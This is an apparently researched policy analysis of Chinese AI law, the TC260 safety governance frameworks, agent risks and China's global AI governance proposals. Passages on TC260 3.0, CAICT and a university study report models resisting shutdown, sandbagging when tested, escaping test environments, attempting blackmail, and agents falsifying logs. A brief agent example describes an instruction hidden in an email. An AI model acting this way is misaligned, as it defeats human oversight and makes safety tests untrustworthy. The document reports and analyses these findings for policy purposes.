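On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions that took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares them with the December 2025 draft. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final rules apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and leave out tutoring bots and office assistants.

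The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation when a user showed signs of suicide or another serious danger. A service with millions of users would need a very large staff for that. The final rules instead require the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

But the agencies made the rules for children stricter. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. Parents must consent before a child under 14 uses a companion service, and providers need separate modes for different age groups. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes the settings that a mode for minors must offer, such as reminders of reality, time limits and parental controls.

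The agencies treated companions much as their predecessors had treated chatbots in 2023. They dropped or weakened requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, and kept or strengthened those the leadership cared about most. But in 2026 the interest they protected was children's welfare, which is some evidence that binding duties can extend beyond political content when a danger is easy to see and worries the public.

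### The Cybersecurity Law

Merits & Tree recorded that China's legislature added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. AI is now covered by one of the country's main security laws, which ranks two levels above the Interim Measures. The provision supports research on theory and algorithms and the building of computing and data infrastructure. It also promises better ethical norms, closer monitoring of risks and stronger safety supervision.

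These are all tasks for the state. When the provision took effect, it gave developers no new test to run or report to submit. AI Safety in China concluded that it introduced no new legal requirements. DLA Piper thinks it may lead to further rules, which is plausible because an agency that wants to require risk assessments can now cite a national law that mentions them.

### The general AI law

China still has no general law on AI. In June 2023, the State Council said it would prepare one for the legislature. Later plans dropped the promise of a single statute and used looser wording. AI Safety in China summarises two essays by Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar mentioned earlier, who denied that the effort had stalled. In her account, lawmakers had turned to updating the whole legal system, for example by revising the road traffic law to deal with assisted driving.

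The project gained momentum again in 2026. In its plan for the year, published on 11 May, the State Council promised faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. But the legislature's plan, published the same day, listed the subject among projects that still needed research and drafting, and set no date for considering a bill. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, as well as safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to 财新网.

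Opponents argue that a general law would be too rigid. AI Safety in China reported that two state media articles in April 2026 called unified legislation premature or inadvisable. In July, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should keep regulating one field at a time and pass a general law when conditions allow, and that future legislation should put innovation and development first. Zhi nevertheless saw a weakness in the present arrangement. In the English extracts published in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), he recommends moving the rules on registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation to give them more authority.

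Legal scholars have meanwhile written several drafts of their own:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, which DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates. It would create a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit.
- Scholars led by Zhang followed in March 2024. Their draft, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), pays special attention to "critical AI", a category that includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use.
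- Nanjing University's draft of April 2026 is only 13 pages long and would leave the details to later rules. It bans some uses outright, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and defines a class of high-risk activities.
- Zhejiang University's draft came out in October 2026. Scholars who spoke to 财新网 said it would protect users' rights while relieving companies of duplicate compliance work and excessive procedures before launch.

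For frontier models, the most important difference among these drafts is what triggers stricter duties. Under the Nanjing draft, those duties depend mainly on what people use AI for, but a system also counts as high-risk if its capacity for large-scale dissemination, automated decisions or social mobilisation could cause systemic risk. That would cover a model that could flood the internet with propaganda, while a model able to help with a pathogen would have to qualify as a danger to life. The 2024 draft comes closer to regulating frontier models themselves, because a large enough model falls into the critical category regardless of how it is used. However, size is a crude measure of danger, and a smaller model trained for biology could fall outside that category. None of these texts has legal force, and officials may ignore all of them.

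Meanwhile, courts have begun to fill the gap. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, covering matters such as deepfakes, copyright and driver assistance. According to the Beijing News, court officials said that companies cannot escape liability merely because an AI system produced the content, but need not foresee and block every harmful answer. They must act once someone whose rights are affected notifies them. Developers who give away open-source code and disclose its functions and risks can avoid liability. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defended this with the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity, and compared the court's rules to a seat belt.

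Shen also stressed that liability for infringement depends on fault, which could matter for severe risks. If a chatbot helped someone carry out an attack, the victims would have to show that its developer had been careless. A developer that had skipped a test might well argue that it had not been careless, because no rule required the test.

### What the rules leave out

The Measures on generative AI apply most fully once a company offers a service to the mainland public. Regulators can then examine what the model produces, how the company handles personal data and where the training material came from. Access through an API also counts as a service, so a company can't avoid the Measures by selling to app developers instead of running its own chatbot.

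Developers have few duties before they offer a model to the public. The Measures regulate training data, but they don't require developers to test for dangerous abilities during training, and they set no limit on computing power and no risk threshold. A developer could train a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks and use it internally for a year without filing anything, because Article 2 exempts companies that don't offer their technology to the public. If the model then attacked an outside system during a test, hacking and network security laws might apply, but only after the damage was done.

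Most requirements in Chinese law apply at the end of development, when a company has a finished product to sell. The Seoul commitments also cover the time before and during training, when the company can still change course easily and nobody outside it has access to the model.

Ethics review is the main exception. On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before work begins. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final measures omit those words. Some projects need a second review by outside experts. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists kinds of development that the authorities single out, including models that can mobilise the public and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health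 is at risk.

A committee of this kind could ask about loss of control long before a chatbot reaches the filing office, but it is uncertain how demanding the committee will be. A company may appoint its own committee or pay a service centre to do the review, and a committee that depends on the company for its work may find it hard to stop an important project. AI Safety in China expects standards still in preparation to settle many of the details.

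### Whether "safety" here means political control

Critics of the Chinese system argue, with considerable evidence, that most of what it calls AI safety is censorship. Zou, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, reads the Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. In TC260-003, the first eight of the 31 risks concern banned content, beginning with subversion of the state, and nine more concern discrimination. The others include breaches of commercial law, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The document also includes a general instruction for developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it has no question bank or pass rate for them.

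AI Safety in China reports that CAICT found the same imbalance, with foreign tests tending to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese tests focusing on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

Defenders can reply that the regulatory system matters more than what it currently checks for. China already has a regulator that examines models before launch, a registry, a body of standards, testers in state institutes, and companies used to submitting results. Sheehan calls such tools "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can reuse them for other purposes. The registry, for example, began with recommendation algorithms in 2021, and officials later extended it to deepfakes and chatbots. Sheehan sees control of information as the main motive for the rules, but says the scholars and officials who shape them also worry about AI's effects on ordinary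 people, such as workers scheduled by algorithms.

Testing appears to be widening. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 authorities were building a benchmark for data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements). CAICT has assessed the security of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. In September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

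The reply is convincing about administrative capacity, since few governments can keep a chatbot off the market until its maker has submitted test results. It is less convincing about the tests, because a chatbot passes even if 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable. That may be reasonable for insults or factual errors, which each do limited harm, but a single correct answer about how to make a pathogen could be enough to cause serious harm. Testers would also need to find out what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to get around its safeguards, and a list of prepared questions is a poor way to do that. The company also writes the questions, and few companies employ people who know which details of a pathogen are dangerous.

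The regulator's lack of expertise may be a further obstacle. In early meetings about the registry, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company representatives resorted to explaining it with metaphors. The officials have had several years to learn since, but their experience is with online content. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC could keep its leading role once regulation moved into fields such as frontier research.

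Some of these changes would be much easier than others. TC260 could add questions about weapons or hacking to its standard, with stricter pass rates, and the filing offices could start using them without any change to the Measures. To require testing of models during training, or of models that a company keeps for its own use, the agencies would have to amend the exemption in Article 2 or issue new rules alongside it. Some of the ministries that signed the 2023 text would probably object that this slows development.

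## How standards bodies turn the doctrine into risks and measures

TC260 could write such questions from its existing list of risks. Every September since 2024, the committee has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risks of AI and what developers, service providers and users should do about them. The framework is advisory, but it shows which risks Chinese regulators and their technical advisers think are worth preparing for, and the same items may later appear in a standard that companies cannot easily ignore.

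The third version appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it under CAC guidance with the CAC's data and technology centre, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other research institutes and companies. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) and the Xinhua report both link the frameworks to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023.

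### Equal weight, with innovation first

Near the start of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 promises to give equal weight to development and security. It then calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of the whole effort. The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) contains the same three commitments in the same order. The second version kept the structure of the first, including its section on principles, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards.

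Read literally, the clauses conflict, because security can't have equal weight if innovation comes first. The combination is less strange in Party usage, where "first priority" is a stock phrase for development in general, much as Xi has called national security the "top priority". The drafters combined familiar formulas and left the trade-off to whoever applies them. A manager who wants to release a model on time and a colleague who wants another month of tests can each quote a clause in support.

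The more detailed principles favour developers in cases of doubt. In version 3.0, TC260 recommends tolerance for new products, room for companies to make and correct mistakes, and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It limits this tolerance with a safety bottom line, which calls for prompt action against serious risks. In 2024 it listed risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and by 2026 it had added risks to human survival and development.

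Version 3.0 also has a principle, absent from version 1.0, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. TC260 asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wants AI to stay under human control at all times. Xi had asked for the same things in Shanghai two months earlier, so this part of his speech quickly entered a technical document.

TC260 listed uncontrollable AI as a risk in September 2024, nearly two years before what Arcesati identified as Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. The idea therefore did not come from the speech, and the experts evidently didn't need a leader's permission to include it. Xi's words may have helped them give it more prominence, since few officials would object to a principle he had just stated.

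### From a distant danger to reported incidents

The principles changed much less than the risks below them.

| Subject | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of risk | Flaws in AI itself; dangers in its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment | Keeps all three |
| Loss of control | Last item on the list, as a future danger | Growing concern | A governing principle, supported by reported incidents |
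| Open models | Flaws in a base model spread to products built on it | Growing concern about abuse | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | Their own category and appendix |
| Grading | General call to grade AI systems | Three criteria and five levels of risk | Same three criteria |
| Advice | Arranged by role, such as developer or user | Arranged by stage of a system's life | Arranged by stage of a system's life |

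Some measures that commentators associate with the later versions were already among TC260's recommendations in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, for example, cites the ability to return to an earlier version of a model as a recommendation of 2.0, and presents work through the United Nations, the G20 and BRICS as a step beyond 1.0.

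TC260 also warned from the beginning, in 2024, that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training sets and to get better at tracing the end uses of their systems. The advice on data is more demanding than it may appear, because it applies before a model exists, whereas most binding duties apply when a company offers a product to the public. Tracing is less useful because a developer can watch for suspicious use on its own servers, but not on the computers of people who have downloaded the model.

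Open models became a larger concern in 2025. Sheehan and Singer write that TC260 showed growing worry about two subjects in version 2.0: the abuse of open models, and loss of control. In version 3.0, TC260 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. The maker of a closed model decides its safety rules alone, and outsiders have trouble auditing them. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the maker can't send a fix to every copy. TC260 doesn't conclude that either kind is worse. An interviewer for CCTV News said that the new version also drew red lines for people who download and use open models, which makes users responsible for at least some of the safety work.

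The treatment of loss of control changed most. In 2024, TC260 listed it last, under ethics, and described AI that might one day gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This description combined ideas from fiction with behaviour that engineers can test for. It came with little practical advice, and the accompanying table listed only one technical remedy, emergency controls for AI systems in important sectors.

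In version 3.0, TC260 describes similar behaviour as a flaw of present models. A model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions that nobody gave it, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse instructions. A separate box in the text describes incidents that companies and researchers had reported, without naming any of them:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the script that would have stopped them.
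- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
- Some used flaws in a test environment to break out of it and enter real outside systems, because this would improve their test scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to control and interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. The second threat matters for filing because, if a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

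CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) had described some of the underlying research eight months earlier. It cites an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, tried blackmail 84 percent of the time. Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. But they do show that the behaviour is possible, which may be enough for a committee to list it as a risk.

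Two other additions since the 2024 text concern the future of AI. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has begun to speed up its own progress by improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Among the principles, TC260 calls for active study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. TC260 asks for very little in either passage. A company can pay attention to self-improvement while it automates its own research as fast as it can, and a call to study norms doesn't commit anyone to adopting them.

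Sheehan warns that 失控, the Chinese term for loss of control, can also refer to an ordinary malfunction, and this applies to TC260's texts too. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no AI-specific definition of the term in Chinese writing, but it distinguishes two general senses. In the first, a machine fails to operate according to its rules or people's wishes, as when a delivery robot drives into a wall. In the second, people lose the ability to manage the machine, as when a system prevents its operators from switching it off. TC260 could mean either when it writes of agents' behaviour getting out of control. Its description of disabled shutdown scripts clearly fits the second sense, so it is better evidence that TC260 is concerned about people losing control of AI.

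Version 3.0 came out during an international debate about these dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published the same day, reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. The CAC also warned that month about loss of control and about AI in biology, which suggests that it is moving closer to TC260's list. But the CAC guides TC260, so their views are hardly independent.

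### Why an export ban counts as a safety risk

Version 3.0 also lists disruption of the AI supply chain, which foreign safety researchers would rarely include among AI risks. TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development, and that they could cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. It classes this as a risk inherent in AI, alongside faulty chips and hidden backdoors. TC260 included nearly the same item in 2024 but did not mention services.

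An American ban on selling advanced chips to China is on the list because the doctrine treats dependence on a foreign supplier for a vital technology, and the slower growth that a cut in supply would cause, as security threats in themselves. The ban doesn't make any model more likely to deceive its users or help with a weapon.

TC260's wording covers both the withdrawal of AI services and shortages of chips. There is an engineering argument for treating the first as a safety risk, because a hospital that relies on an AI service has a safety problem if a foreign government can make the company withdraw it overnight. The argument is much weaker when a shortage of chips only means that a developer has to train its next model more slowly.

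The measures TC260 recommended in its 2024 text are largely industrial policy. They include sharing knowledge, releasing technology as open source, developing chips and software jointly, and using a wider range of suppliers. A company that adapts its model to a Chinese chip can therefore present the work as a contribution to AI safety. A comparison of Chinese and foreign companies' safety efforts would have to exclude such work, because it does nothing about dangerous models.

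Open-source release also carries both a benefit and a risk. It protects China against a cut in supply, since no foreign government can easily withdraw software that has already been widely copied. But the same copying prevents a developer from repairing a dangerous model after release. TC260 recognises the benefit and the risk in separate places and doesn't explain how a developer should weigh them.

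### How to grade a risk

TC260 wants the strength of a safety measure to depend on how serious the risk is. In version 3.0, it names three main criteria for judging seriousness: where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The second version had already introduced these criteria, along with five risk levels that SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

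An AI system that helps a power company run its grid has a much riskier application scenario than one that writes the company's newsletter, because a mistake could cut off electricity to hospitals. The level of intelligence also matters. If the system only suggests settings, an engineer can catch a bad suggestion, but if it plans and makes changes by itself, a mistake may take effect before anyone notices. Risk also depends on scale, since a fault at one substation affects a district, while the same fault across a province could affect tens of millions of people.

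Under these criteria, a system that advises engineers at one substation might rank as moderate, while one that runs a provincial grid on its own might rank as major or extremely serious. The power company could lower the risk by requiring a person to approve every change, or by starting with one district. It would also need a way to return to manual operation, which TC260 recommended in 2024 for important sectors.

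Two experts could still grade the same system differently, because the criteria don't specify how many substations make a risk "considerable", or whether a very intelligent system in a minor use is worse than a simple one in an important use. According to SESEC, TC260 was inviting experts in 2025 to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, so the committee presumably thought graders needed more guidance.

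The method suits the power company better than the developer of a general-purpose model. When a developer finishes such a model, it doesn't yet know most of the ways people will use it, and it may never know if it publishes the weights. Scale can also be misleading, because a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen is extremely dangerous even if only one person ever uses it that way. Of the three criteria, only the level of intelligence describes the model itself, and a general measure of intelligence would not show whether the model knows how to culture a virus.

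A careful grader could address this by assuming the worst plausible use, which would bring the method close to a risk threshold as the Seoul commitments use the term. But the three criteria don't require companies to make that assumption, and a company that wants a low grade has a reason to describe its model as an office assistant.

In its 2024 text, TC260 made a proposal that fits frontier models better. Developers would have to register any system whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold, and such systems would need safety protection from the design stage onwards. TC260 gave no number for the threshold. The proposal resembles the "critical AI" category in the scholars' draft law of the same year.

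### Agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Chinese policy opinions from 2026, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, define them as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Officials want to promote both the "standardized application" and the "innovative development" of agents, which reflects the doctrine's paired aims of security and development.

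In version 3.0, TC260 gives agents their own place in the list of risks and a nine-page management framework in Appendix 2, three times as long as the appendix on grading. The list has four groups of risks. An agent that pays a company's suppliers and has access to its email and bank account can illustrate them.

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals the agent's login details, or the company gives it access to accounts that it doesn't need. It can then make payments that nobody intended to allow.
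- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands an instruction to settle all open invoices and pays the disputed ones as well. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an email and give the agent a new goal.
- **Tools.** The agent looks up bank details through an outside service that an attacker has tampered with, and sends the money to the wrong account.
- **Memory.** The agent stores the false bank details and uses them again the next month, after the company has repaired the service.

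All of these are ordinary security or reliability failures, which a company would want to prevent even if it had never heard of loss of control. This makes standards on agents relatively easy to reconcile with the doctrine. Businesses won't give an agent access to their bank accounts until they trust it, so rules that make agents trustworthy help companies sell them.

TC260 had already published a 90-page report on agents in the spring of 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report identified 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action, most of them immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The newsletter saw some concern about human control in the recommended measures, which include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

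The more worrying behaviour is an agent attacking something in order to do its job. In its section on network security, TC260 describes agents that pursue a legitimate task, form the intention to attack by themselves and carry out the attack without a human order. It says serious cases could lead to large incidents without warning. A security official can readily understand this loss of control because the result looks much like an ordinary cyberattack.

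A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile found related behaviour when it put ten leading models into situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China. When shutdown seemed possible, agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Stronger reasoning didn't reduce the misbehaviour, but it made the agents break rules more openly. The lack of an honest way to finish surely raised the rates, but real employers also give impossible tasks, and their agents will sometimes have the same choice.

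### How a framework becomes a yardstick

Companies don't have to follow this advice just because it appears in a framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products. In the fuller Chinese interview with CCTV News (央视新闻), Wen called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen doesn't speak for the CAC, but filing reviewers already use a recommended standard in this way.

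Advice usually reaches that point in stages:

1. TC260 names a risk and a general remedy in a framework.
2. Experts turn the remedy into a guide or technical document with more detailed steps.
3. Companies try it out, and industry associations collect examples of what worked.
4. A standards committee turns the common practice into a standard.
5. Regulators and testing bodies use the standard to judge companies.

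The third and fourth stages give companies considerable influence. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance described how associations can bring security firms and their customers together to write group standards, some of which then become industry or national standards. Participants know what is technically possible, which helps to avoid requirements like the 2023 one that chatbots be perfectly accurate, but they also stand to gain from standards they already meet.

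Like TC260, the industry ministry's AI standards committee is working on safety standards, and it published a plan for them in July 2025. CAICT says it is leading work on an industry standard for how companies manage AI risks. A developer may therefore have to meet one set of standards from the CAC's side of the government, which puts network and content security first, and another from a ministry that wants its industry to grow.

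Emergency response is an example of a subject that narrowed as it passed through these stages. In 2024, TC260 called for a system for handling AI safety hazards, security threats and incidents in general, with written plans and regular drills. The next stage, the 2025 guide on emergency response for generative AI services, dealt mainly with forbidden content, as Sheehan pointed out. Forbidden content is the kind of emergency that the CAC knows best and that a chatbot company is most likely to have.

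A plan for forbidden content is of limited use if an agent breaks into another company's network. Staff deal with a bad answer by deleting it, correcting the model and informing the regulator. For a break-in, they would have to cut the agent's connections, cancel every password it might have obtained, warn the victim and preserve the records before the agent could alter them. Researchers at Tianjin University have built AIR, a system that detects such incidents while an agent is running, guides the agent through containment and repair, and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. AI Safety in China reports success rates above 90 percent for detection, repair and removal of the cause. A broader guide could therefore draw on existing technical work.

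Standards on agents are at an earlier stage. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's spring report proposed eight and prioritized six for the next one or two years. These cover security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework will probably come first. If TC260 keeps to this timetable, regulators could have standards for assessing agents by 2028. But companies are already selling agents, and TC260's account of breakouts in tests suggests that problems will arise before the standards are ready.

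Officials also need people who can do the measuring. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, told CNR that evaluation should combine a company's own assessment, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre admitted in the same report that routine expert testing was still incomplete for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. These problems are more familiar than a model that deceives its testers, so regulators are probably even less ready to deal with deception.

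### How CAICT sets priorities

CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) offers companies a method for deciding which risks in the framework to address first. A company estimates how likely each risk is and how much damage it could do, then compares the result with the level of risk that the company and society can accept. A risk far above the acceptable level has high priority, one at about that level has medium priority, and one far below it has low priority.

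CAICT recommends that a company set up a special team with its own budget for a high-priority risk. If the risk has a large effect on a particular use and the company can't reduce it soon, CAICT advises the company to consider postponing or cancelling deployment. The company should prefer cheap measures that reduce the risk where they exist. It may accept low-priority risks and keep monitoring them, because CAICT considers eliminating risk entirely neither possible nor worth pursuing.

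The doctrine affects this method through the acceptable level of risk. According to CAICT, that level may depend on the law, industry standards, social ethics and the state of economic development. A country that badly needs growth could reasonably accept more risk from AI than a richer one. An official who believes that falling behind is itself dangerous could raise the acceptable level for every AI product.

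CAICT does not assign loss of control to a priority class when it explains the method. A company that considers it both possible and disastrous would give it high priority. Another could follow CAICT's advice and still give it medium or low priority if it judged the risk very unlikely. The priority therefore depends on the company's estimate of likelihood, and nobody has good data for the gravest dangers. CAICT acknowledged in 2026 that the probability of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons is difficult to calculate. The probability of a system escaping human control is surely no easier to calculate.

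CAICT's own attention seems to have moved towards problems that trouble businesses now. Its 2026 report notes, with apparent approval, that governments and companies have turned from "macro" risks to the concrete ones that prevent industry from using AI. Its safety benchmark has changed similarly. The first version, in April 2024, included questions on a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, whereas an update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. One would expect this emphasis under the doctrine, since a model that invents facts is hard to sell. But testers in any country might prefer to test for hallucination, because they can measure it with a list of questions and correct answers.

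Some advice in the same 2026 report goes further than TC260's. CAICT, a state institute, recommends that Chinese companies look for hidden abilities by making tests hard to distinguish from real use, disguising dangerous tasks in chemistry and biology as routine ones, and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers. It also tells them to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, which is very close to recommending a risk threshold. CAICT gives OpenAI's framework as an example and says it permits the release of models only up to a medium level of risk. That description fits OpenAI's original framework better than the 2025 revision CAICT cites, which lets OpenAI release more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards.

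### What would stop a release

None of the three frameworks can force a developer to halt, and they carry no penalties. The 2024 text doesn't include a voluntary halt either. TC260 advised developers to test regularly, define each test's aims in advance, write detailed reports and propose improvements, but not to decide beforehand which results would keep a model from release. A developer could find that its model gives expert help with nerve agents, record this, propose an improvement for the next version and release the current one, while still following the testing procedure. It would be ignoring TC260's general advice to remove features that people might abuse, but TC260 attached no test or pass mark to that advice.

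TC260 gave officials more room to intervene in version 3.0. The safety bottom line calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development, and an official could argue that stopping a model is one. A Chinese regulator would still need the legal power to stop it, and the Measures on generative AI don't provide that power for a model the public can't yet use.

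## How the doctrine appears in China's proposals for global AI governance

China began offering the doctrine to other governments soon after writing it into its own rules. On 18 October 2023, two months after the Measures on generative AI took effect, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security".

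Chinese officials use the doctrine at home to balance development and security. In diplomacy, China can also use it to criticize other governments, because a government that blocks chip exports for its own security is holding back another country's development.

### The Initiative article by article

The ministry did not number the Initiative's eleven articles. The table numbers them in order and sorts them by whether they mainly concern the right to develop AI, security against its risks, or authority over it. It puts privacy and discrimination under security, as TC260's documents do.

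| Article | What China proposes | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI should improve people's wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change | Development |
| 2 | Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws; nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere abroad | Authority |
| 3 | Countries should stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and be prudent about military uses | Security |
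| 4 | All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI; they should share it as open source and oppose exclusive groups and technological monopolies | Development |
| 5 | Testing should depend on risk levels, and AI should always remain under human control | Security |
| 6 | Laws should protect privacy and data | Security |
| 7 | Developers should avoid discrimination in data, algorithms and products | Security |
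| 8 | Countries should set up ethical review and make clear who is responsible | Security |
| 9 | Countries should decide by consensus, move gradually and respect differences in national policy | Authority |
| 10 | Countries should use AI itself to prevent AI risks | Security |
| 11 | Developing countries should get more help and a greater voice; the UN should host talks on an international institution | Development and authority |

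More articles cover security than any other topic, but few of them would require anyone to do anything specific. In Article 5, the most relevant to frontier AI, China asks developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable and to keep them under human control. The article doesn't specify how many risk levels there should be, who would run the tests, or what result would show a loss of human control, so a developer could accept all of it without changing its plans for the next model.

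China was more definite about development. In Article 4 it opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly refers to American controls on chips.

The articles on authority allow strict regulation, provided that each government writes its own. Under Article 2, an American company in China must follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese company in Brazil must follow Brazilian law, which could include safety tests. National laws may not be enough when a danger crosses borders, such as when an agent running in one country attacks a hospital in another. Article 9 would let any country that objected block a common limit.

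Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, Gao Lin of the CAC proposed to a meeting of TC260 that the Initiative should guide the writing of domestic standards, according to SESEC.

In the same week, China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in a declaration that many AI risks are international and "best addressed through international cooperation". China signed even though a Western government hosted the summit and it took place outside the United Nations, where Beijing prefers to negotiate.

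### From the Initiative to WAICO

China released its next major proposal, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its treatment of security is much more practical. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the plan's 13 points include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for exchanging information about threats, more research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and safety guidelines for open-source communities.

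In the plan, China also promised to help poorer countries gain real access to AI, and backed the creation of a UN scientific panel and a regular UN dialogue among governments. It wanted technical standards to come from established international organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union.

Concordia AI doubted that much would follow from the safety proposals, because the conference had issued the plan and no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

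At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its announced aims were to spread the benefits of innovation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and coordinate governance. The first two aims concern development, and the third covers safety only as part of making AI beneficial.

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Chatham House describes all the founders as countries of the Global South, which stretches the term, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus and Serbia among them. The United States did not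 sign. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and four other states signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), an institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

WAICO only partly fits Article 11 of the Initiative, in which China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but it is an independent organisation based in Shanghai. China therefore supports a central role for the UN while building a second forum in which it will probably have much more influence.

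WAICO's funding is unclear. The Foreign Ministry gave no budget at the signing, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that members were still settling its leadership and governance. The most definite offer of resources is for training. Chatham House reports that China plans some 5,000 places through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union, BRICS and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

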